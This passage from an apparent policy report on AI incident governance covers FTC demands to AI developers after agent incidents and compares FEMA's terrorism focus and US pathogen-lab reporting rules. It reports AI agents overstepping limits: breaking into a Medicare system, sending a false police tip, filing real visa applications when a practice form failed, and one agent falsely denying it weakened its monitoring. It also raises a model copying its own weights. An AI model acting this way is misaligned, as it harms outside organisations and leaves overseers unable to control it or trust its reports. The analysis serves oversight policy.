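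On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena used to gather evidence before possible litigation. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month, according to Axios, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

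The companies had to comply with the FTC's demands, whereas the October guidance was voluntary. The matter had not reached the FTC through mandatory incident reporting. The FTC treated the incidents as possible consumer harms, closer to a product failure than to a cyberattack. On that basis it could compel the companies to hand over internal documents, which the testing centre at NIST has never been able to do.

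To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. This probably explains the agency's interest in marketing. If a developer had promised customers that its agents stay within their permissions, but its own records showed that they often did not, the FTC could compare the promise with the records without settling whether the agents were misaligned, faulty or badly supervised.

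The FTC would find it harder to pursue a company that had promised little, because it would have to show that the company's conduct was unfair. Unfair conduct must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The Medicare breach and the British test are valuable warnings about how agents behave, but neither is known to have injured any consumer.

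The FTC could still be relevant to the Australian case. OpenAI is an American company, and the FTC's powers extend to some practices in foreign commerce when important conduct takes place in the United States. But Services Australia was a victim of the agent, not a customer misled about it. Even a successful case would normally end in an order governing the company's future conduct, which might require outside assessments and could bring penalties if broken. The FTC also has no laboratory that can establish why a model exceeds its instructions.

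### Did existing agencies cope?

There is a fairly strong case that agencies responded once they knew what had happened. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of OpenAI's email. The British institute stopped its tests within an hour, told the public within weeks and produced a serious study of the model's behaviour within three months. The FTC demanded documents under its existing powers. No officials in these cases refused to act on the grounds that an AI system had acted without instructions, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

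GovAI's brief supports the opposing view, that the authorities became involved late and by chance. According to the brief, several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Two further cases that Anthropic disclosed in October fit this description.

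In July 2026, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police criticised the delay.

In the other case, a model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The repeat in August suggests that Anthropic had either not noticed the May applications or not fixed the cause.

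The visa case is the best evidence that an incident can fall outside every agency's mandate. The State Department processed none of the applications and said its systems had never been compromised, so it had no intrusion to repair and no stolen data to report. No customer had bought anything. Hoefer thought the event closely resembled the control incidents that federal agencies defined a week later, and no older category fits it as closely.

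The White House responded through its Super Intelligence Force, which declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and then put Emil Michael, a senior War Department official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The task force had no statutory authority, so it had to rely on the government's influence over the companies.

Immediate disclosure could have saved Australia most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when the company is not known to have noticed anything. If a disclosure deadline starts at discovery, developers have no added reason to look for incidents and may benefit from looking less. GovAI's recommendations go beyond a disclosure deadline and would require developers to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and report near misses as well as incidents during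 training, testing and internal use.

Some of the discoveries came from deliberate checks. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and the British institute's security team was deliberately monitoring network traffic. Luck played a larger part in limiting the damage. In several of the British cases, AISI wrote, "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. A tired volunteer could have approved the code. More such incidents are likely, since OpenAI told MPs in October "I cannot assure the committee" when they asked about rogue AI, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026).

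The favourable record also includes only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. Agencies could not have dealt with the rest, and nobody knows how many there were. The FTC's intervention could harm disclosure as well as help it. Hoefer warns that a candid incident report is as useful to a prosecutor, regulator or plaintiff as to engineers trying to prevent a repeat. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their agents' misconduct and then received subpoenas about safety incidents, so lawyers for a competitor might reasonably advise it to write less down.

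GovAI proposes to pilot safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and honest reports. With such protection, OpenAI might have emailed Canberra sooner. But it could also shield a company that had advertised an agent as safe while its engineers were recording break-ins, unless the protection covered only the report and left the FTC free to pursue the advertising.

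## Earlier US cases in disaster planning and laboratory safety

Official AI risk lists are only a few years old, and most people first heard of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026, so there has been little time to see whether a list's wording changes what an agency does. Two American cases have a longer record. In 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which prepared for hurricanes and industrial accidents, joined the Department of Homeland Security, which had been created to stop terrorists. In the same period, federal officials were extending rules on dangerous pathogens. Those rules began as a defence against bioterrorism but came to cover laboratory accidents too.

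### Fifteen scenarios without an accident

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, President Jimmy Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Its two missions were to help the government survive a foreign attack and to help states respond to natural disasters. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that the two had "coexisted uneasily". On 1 March 2003 FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress had established after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

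That December, President George W. Bush told DHS to set a national preparedness goal for "all hazards", meaning terrorist attacks, natural disasters and accidents, with special emphasis on terrorism. The White House's Homeland Security Council supplied fifteen scenarios as a starting point. Planners worked out the tasks each scenario would require, then the capabilities needed to perform them. The scenarios, set out in the *National Planning Scenarios* (2006), were also meant to be the basis for designing national exercises.

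Twelve of the fifteen scenarios were attacks. They included a nuclear bomb, anthrax, plague, nerve gas, contaminated food and a cyber attack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. None of the fifteen was an accident, such as a chlorine tank failing because of a bad valve, although one had terrorists blow up a chlorine tank.

The council left out events for which it thought the country already had well-tested responses, and events that would need only some of the capabilities on the list, according to *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The council excluded industrial accidents, transport accidents and floods on these grounds. It omitted nuclear plant accidents partly because federal rules already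 required robust emergency planning at every plant.

A danger can therefore be missing from a list because someone already handles it. American nuclear plants had a regulator and emergency plans whether or not they appeared among the fifteen scenarios. But when the US testing centre's tasks omitted AI autonomy in 2025, no other agency had a comparable plan for it.

DHS did not rank the scenarios by likelihood, whereas British officials score each risk in their national register. Some state and local officials asked GAO why twelve attacks were a sensible basis for planning. DHS answered that the scenarios only had to cover the full range of responses the country might need. This is a fair reason to use the scenarios to work out capabilities, but a weaker reason to design exercises around them, because people get better at what they practise.

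For the attack scenarios, DHS also developed "prequels" about an invented enemy, the Universal Adversary, to help officials plan how to stop an attack before it happened.

### What the capabilities had in common

GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities produced by the planning process applied to every kind of emergency. Search and rescue, evacuation, firefighting and emergency medical care are useful whatever the cause. One expert described the Pentagon on 11 September as five familiar jobs at once: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. DHS officials estimated that about 80% of the necessary tasks were the same in every scenario.

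Combining accidents and attacks makes sense, at least in emergency response. A city that trains its ambulance crews for a bombing also prepares them for a gas explosion. Similarly, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital would take the same first steps whether someone had directed the agent to do it or the agent had acted on its own.

The other six capabilities applied only to terrorism, and five of them made up the entire "prevention" category. GAO explained that intelligence can stop a terrorist attack but nobody can prevent a hurricane. But companies and regulators routinely prevent accidents such as chemical spills and train crashes through inspections, maintenance and better design. DHS had defined prevention as deterring, detecting and stopping terrorists, so its prevention capabilities did not cover accidents, which other agencies worked to prevent.

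For misalignment, this gap would matter more than the overlap in response, because an agency that thought prevention meant catching attackers would have no reason to ask a developer to retrain a model.

### Where the grants went

GAO also classified federal grants for police, fire and other emergency services as either focused on terrorism or meant for all hazards. The shares in the last column are calculated from its figures.

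| Fiscal year | Terrorism grants ($ million) | All-hazards grants ($ million) | Terrorism share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | 103 | 56% |
| 2002 | 403 | 538 | 43% |
| 2003 | 2,500 | 918 | 73% |
| 2004 | 2,925 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 2005 | 2,385 | 960 | 71% |
| 2006 (proposed) | 2,640 | 720 | 79% |

The big shift came in fiscal 2003, so the scenarios, which the council produced in 2004, can't have caused it. Between 2001 and 2003, Congress had written terrorism into the laws behind the three largest grant programmes, and the scenarios followed the same priority. On this evidence, the list recorded a decision that legislators had already made, as the rival explanation predicts.

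A statute that reserves money to prepare for "acts of terrorism" is also a kind of risk list, and such wording affected what local officials could buy. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House select committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes how Terry Ebbert, the homeland security director of New Orleans, was refused grant money for inexpensive flat-bottomed boats that police and firefighters could use for flood rescues. Alabama held or joined about 50 exercises a year, and its officials said that federal funding rules required a terrorist threat in almost all of them, although state officials considered natural disasters much more likely.

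GAO heard similar complaints from emergency departments. Of 39 that answered a question about DHS's training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. In a larger group of 69 departments, 37 wanted more freedom to spend grants on the events they were most likely to face. GAO did not choose the departments at random, so the figures don't describe the whole country.

Officials in Washington replied that the rules were more flexible than people thought. Suzanne Mencer, who had run the office that awarded the grants, said a city could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also be useful in a terrorist attack. She thought some local officials saw the words about weapons of mass destruction and wrongly assumed the grants excluded things like radios. In fiscal 2004 the grants paid for $925 million of communications equipment that would work in any emergency.

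Mencer was defending her own programme, and the refused boats suggest that some of the restrictions were real. But if she was even partly right, a heading had discouraged purchases that the rules allowed. Staff at the US AI testing centre might likewise avoid proposing misalignment work that their list of tasks permits.

All-hazards grants also rose ninefold between 2001 and 2005, to $960 million. The Heritage Foundation used the spending figures to argue that DHS had not neglected natural disasters. However, $715 million of the 2005 total went to a programme for fire departments. The main grant programme for state emergency planning received $180 million, and Louisiana officials said its grants covered only about half of what they needed.

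### Who prepared for which danger

Congress also had to decide which office would be responsible for terrorism preparedness. Bush had proposed giving it to FEMA, which would then have prepared for terrorism as well as other disasters. Congress instead gave it to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which it moved from the Justice Department to DHS, and left FEMA responsible for other disasters. The House select committee reported that the aim was to give terrorism preparedness to an organisation with a strong background in law enforcement.

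This is the clearest support in the FEMA case for the early steps of the claim about lists. Officials described the danger by who would cause it, then gave responsibility for it to an office with experience of pursuing such people. In late 2003 the homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, proposed moving most state and local grants, including those for natural disasters, to the same office. He and his aides thought that preparedness in an age of terrorism needed a law enforcement component.

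FEMA's director, Michael Brown, objected that separating preparation from response could make the response "ineffective and uncoordinated", but Ridge overruled him. Brown later complained that the changes had divided one mission into "two artificially separate preparedness categories".

*A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2006) describes the consequences. After the grants moved, FEMA could no longer require states to hold particular exercises, and its regional staff had to divert scarce travel money to attend the ones states chose. The office that took over the grants wrote the yearly guidance for the main all-hazards grant without input from FEMA employees who knew about natural disasters. That office was now responsible for both hurricanes and terrorism, but its staff and habits came only from work on terrorism.

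A similar merger could easily happen with AI. If a cybersecurity agency became responsible for misalignment as well as hacking, people who understood only hackers might write its tests for both.

### Hurricane Katrina and the reform of 2006

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. The levees failed, much of New Orleans flooded, and more than 1,500 people died, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The committee concluded that a reorganisation driven mainly by terrorism, but meant to prepare the country for both terrorist attacks and natural disasters, had failed its first major test.

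The DHS Office of Inspector General similarly wrote that terrorism had "overshadowed" natural hazards "both in perception and in application". It noted that the Gulf Coast had received 91 federal disaster and emergency declarations in the ten years to September 2005, all for natural hazards. The House select committee also found DHS unprepared, but thought that in some respects FEMA's response had been greater than ever and that the storm had simply overwhelmed the agency.

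Much of the decline began before terrorism became the priority, and the fifteen scenarios do not explain that part of it. FEMA stopped holding large-scale exercises in 1998, while it was still an independent agency, because some staff thought smaller ones were more useful. In 2000 it dropped a requirement that states rehearse a natural disaster as part of a four-year cycle. Its exercise budget fell by more than 90% over ten years, to less than $200,000, while one large exercise cost at least $500,000.

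Hurricane planning for New Orleans is even stronger evidence that listing a danger is not enough. In 2001 FEMA ranked a major hurricane there among the three most likely catastrophes in the United States, and a major hurricane was also one of the fifteen scenarios. Yet FEMA didn't get the $4.5 million it requested to write catastrophe plans for five high-risk communities. It cut other programmes to pay for Hurricane Pam, a planning exercise held in July 2004. FEMA's leaders never approved money for a second round, due in April 2005, which would have covered transport, communications and security. The plan for southeast Louisiana was still a draft when Katrina struck.

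An appendix to the Senate report *Hurricane Katrina* records that Brown said he had repeatedly told White House officials that FEMA lacked the money and staff for a catastrophe. He had an obvious interest in saying so after the disaster, but he had made similar points in written warnings before it. The boats might have helped, though they would not have repaired the levees, and nobody can show that different grant rules would have saved a particular number of lives.

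After Hurricane Katrina, some members of Congress wanted to make FEMA independent again, while others wanted to reunite preparation and response inside DHS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Reorganization Legislation in the 109th Congress*. A Senate committee proposed replacing FEMA with a new agency within DHS. In September 2006, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which kept FEMA in DHS. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* explains that the act restored some of FEMA's lost work, gave the agency new missions and widened its authority before and after disasters.

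So Congress kept responsibility for attacks and other disasters in one department but gave more of the preparation to the agency that would respond to them. Results were mixed at first. In a March review, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2008) cited earlier testimony that the "New FEMA" had made progress but was not fully prepared for a catastrophe.

Officials also changed how they chose dangers for national planning. A later presidential directive based preparedness on the threats that posed "the greatest risk", and the homeland security secretary led an assessment to identify them. The Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* describes that assessment. Under this approach, officials compared rare attacks with common disasters on likelihood as well as damage.

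DHS had already loosened its grant rules in its guidance for fiscal 2006, which allowed states to use one of the largest terrorism grants to prepare for other catastrophes if the work also helped against terrorism. Officials evidently had some freedom in applying the terrorism laws, and they used more of it after a hurricane.

### Theft, loss and release

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are a closer parallel to AI companies, because pathogens can be stolen from them or escape by accident. The US government's *select agent* rules apply to a list of bacteria, viruses and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Congress first asked for such rules in 1996, after a man with white supremacist links ordered plague bacteria by mail. Those rules covered transfers between laboratories. After someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001, killing five people,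 Congress extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses a listed agent.

Two agencies run the programme: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for threats to people, and part of the Agriculture Department for threats to animals and plants. A laboratory must register, keep an inventory, and write plans for security, safety and emergencies. The FBI checks the people who will have access. Inspectors can visit, and the two agencies can suspend a laboratory's registration.

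The reporting rule works as follows:

1. A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately tell the CDC or the Agriculture Department, as well as law enforcement. This applies even if it later finds the missing material.
2. A laboratory that discovers a release, meaning that an agent has exposed a worker or got outside the containment barriers, must also tell the CDC or the Agriculture Department immediately.
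3. In either case, it must send a fuller written report within seven days.

None of these duties depends on intent. When a vial goes missing, a scientist may have stolen it, miscounted, or destroyed it without updating the records. The laboratory has to report the loss before it knows which of these happened. Police can then investigate a possible theft while health officials trace anyone exposed. Under a similar US rule for AI, a developer that found an unexplained copy of its model's weights would have to report it at once, then find out whether a spy or the model itself had made the copy.

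The rules work this way partly because the list names organisms. Plague bacteria are on it whether the concern is terrorism or an accident such as a torn glove, so adding an organism changes what laboratories must do about both risks. When the government added the virus that causes SARS in 2012, laboratories that held it had to register, although the underlying law stayed the same. In this case the wording of the list clearly changed who had to act, because Congress had attached duties to whatever the list contained.

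Institutions sometimes fail to report incidents even when they are required to. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium listed as a select agent, and the university did not tell the CDC until the following year, after an outside group pressed for its records. The CDC then suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university paid a $1 million penalty. Federal officials had no such power over OpenAI when it took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

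### No owner for the laboratories as a whole

The select agent programme covers only listed organisms, but some high-containment laboratories, those at the top two of four biosafety levels, work only with unlisted pathogens such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Federal agencies supervised the laboratories they funded or ran, and various workplace and research rules applied to others.

GAO told Congress in 2007 that no single federal agency was responsible for tracking all these laboratories or assessing their combined risk, and nobody knew how many there were. GAO repeated the finding in 2009 and recommended that the president's national security adviser choose one body to conduct regular government-wide evaluations of the laboratories.

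The number of laboratories grew after 2001, largely because the government funded research on defences against biological attack. Each new laboratory gave more people access to dangerous organisms and created another place where an accident could happen. An agency could cite the threat of terrorism to justify its own laboratory without asking whether the country as a whole had too many. GAO's finding supports the idea that a focus on attackers can leave no agency responsible for accidents. But the anthrax letters and the funding that followed them, rather than the select agent list, caused the expansion.

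A focus on theft also influenced inspections. In a 2017 report on the select agent programme, GAO described experts' concerns about how much time inspectors spent counting vials and checking inventory records. A thief could take a tiny sample without changing the vial count, then grow more of the organism. The experts thought inspectors could do more good by spending that time on other aspects of safety and security. Rules that cover accidents and misuse equally on paper can therefore still lead to inspections that focus more on one than the other.

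The same report found that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw, because the CDC and the Agriculture Department had their own laboratories. Britain's AI Security Institute was in a similar position when it investigated its own agents' attacks.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

FEMA's neglect of natural hazards harmed the response to hurricanes and other disasters that would have happened anyway. Developers can train AI systems to behave better, so neglecting misalignment could also make incidents more frequent. The FEMA case may therefore understate the harm of looking only for attackers.

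FEMA's planners had decades of records on floods and storms, so they could leave floods off a list of scenarios with some confidence that fire departments knew what to do. No comparable record exists for AI agents that act without instruction.

A pathogen resembles an AI model in that both can spread from a single copy. Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent can also hide a safety failure from staff. One of OpenAI's agents, for example, falsely denied having weakened its monitoring. Inspectors who rely on a developer's records may therefore need a way to check whether an agent has altered them.

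Dangerous organisms are also easier to list than dangerous models. The plague bacterium has much the same effect on people in any laboratory, while a model's danger depends heavily on its tools and permissions. A list of models could identify the developers that must report, but officials would still need to know what each customer allows its agents to do.
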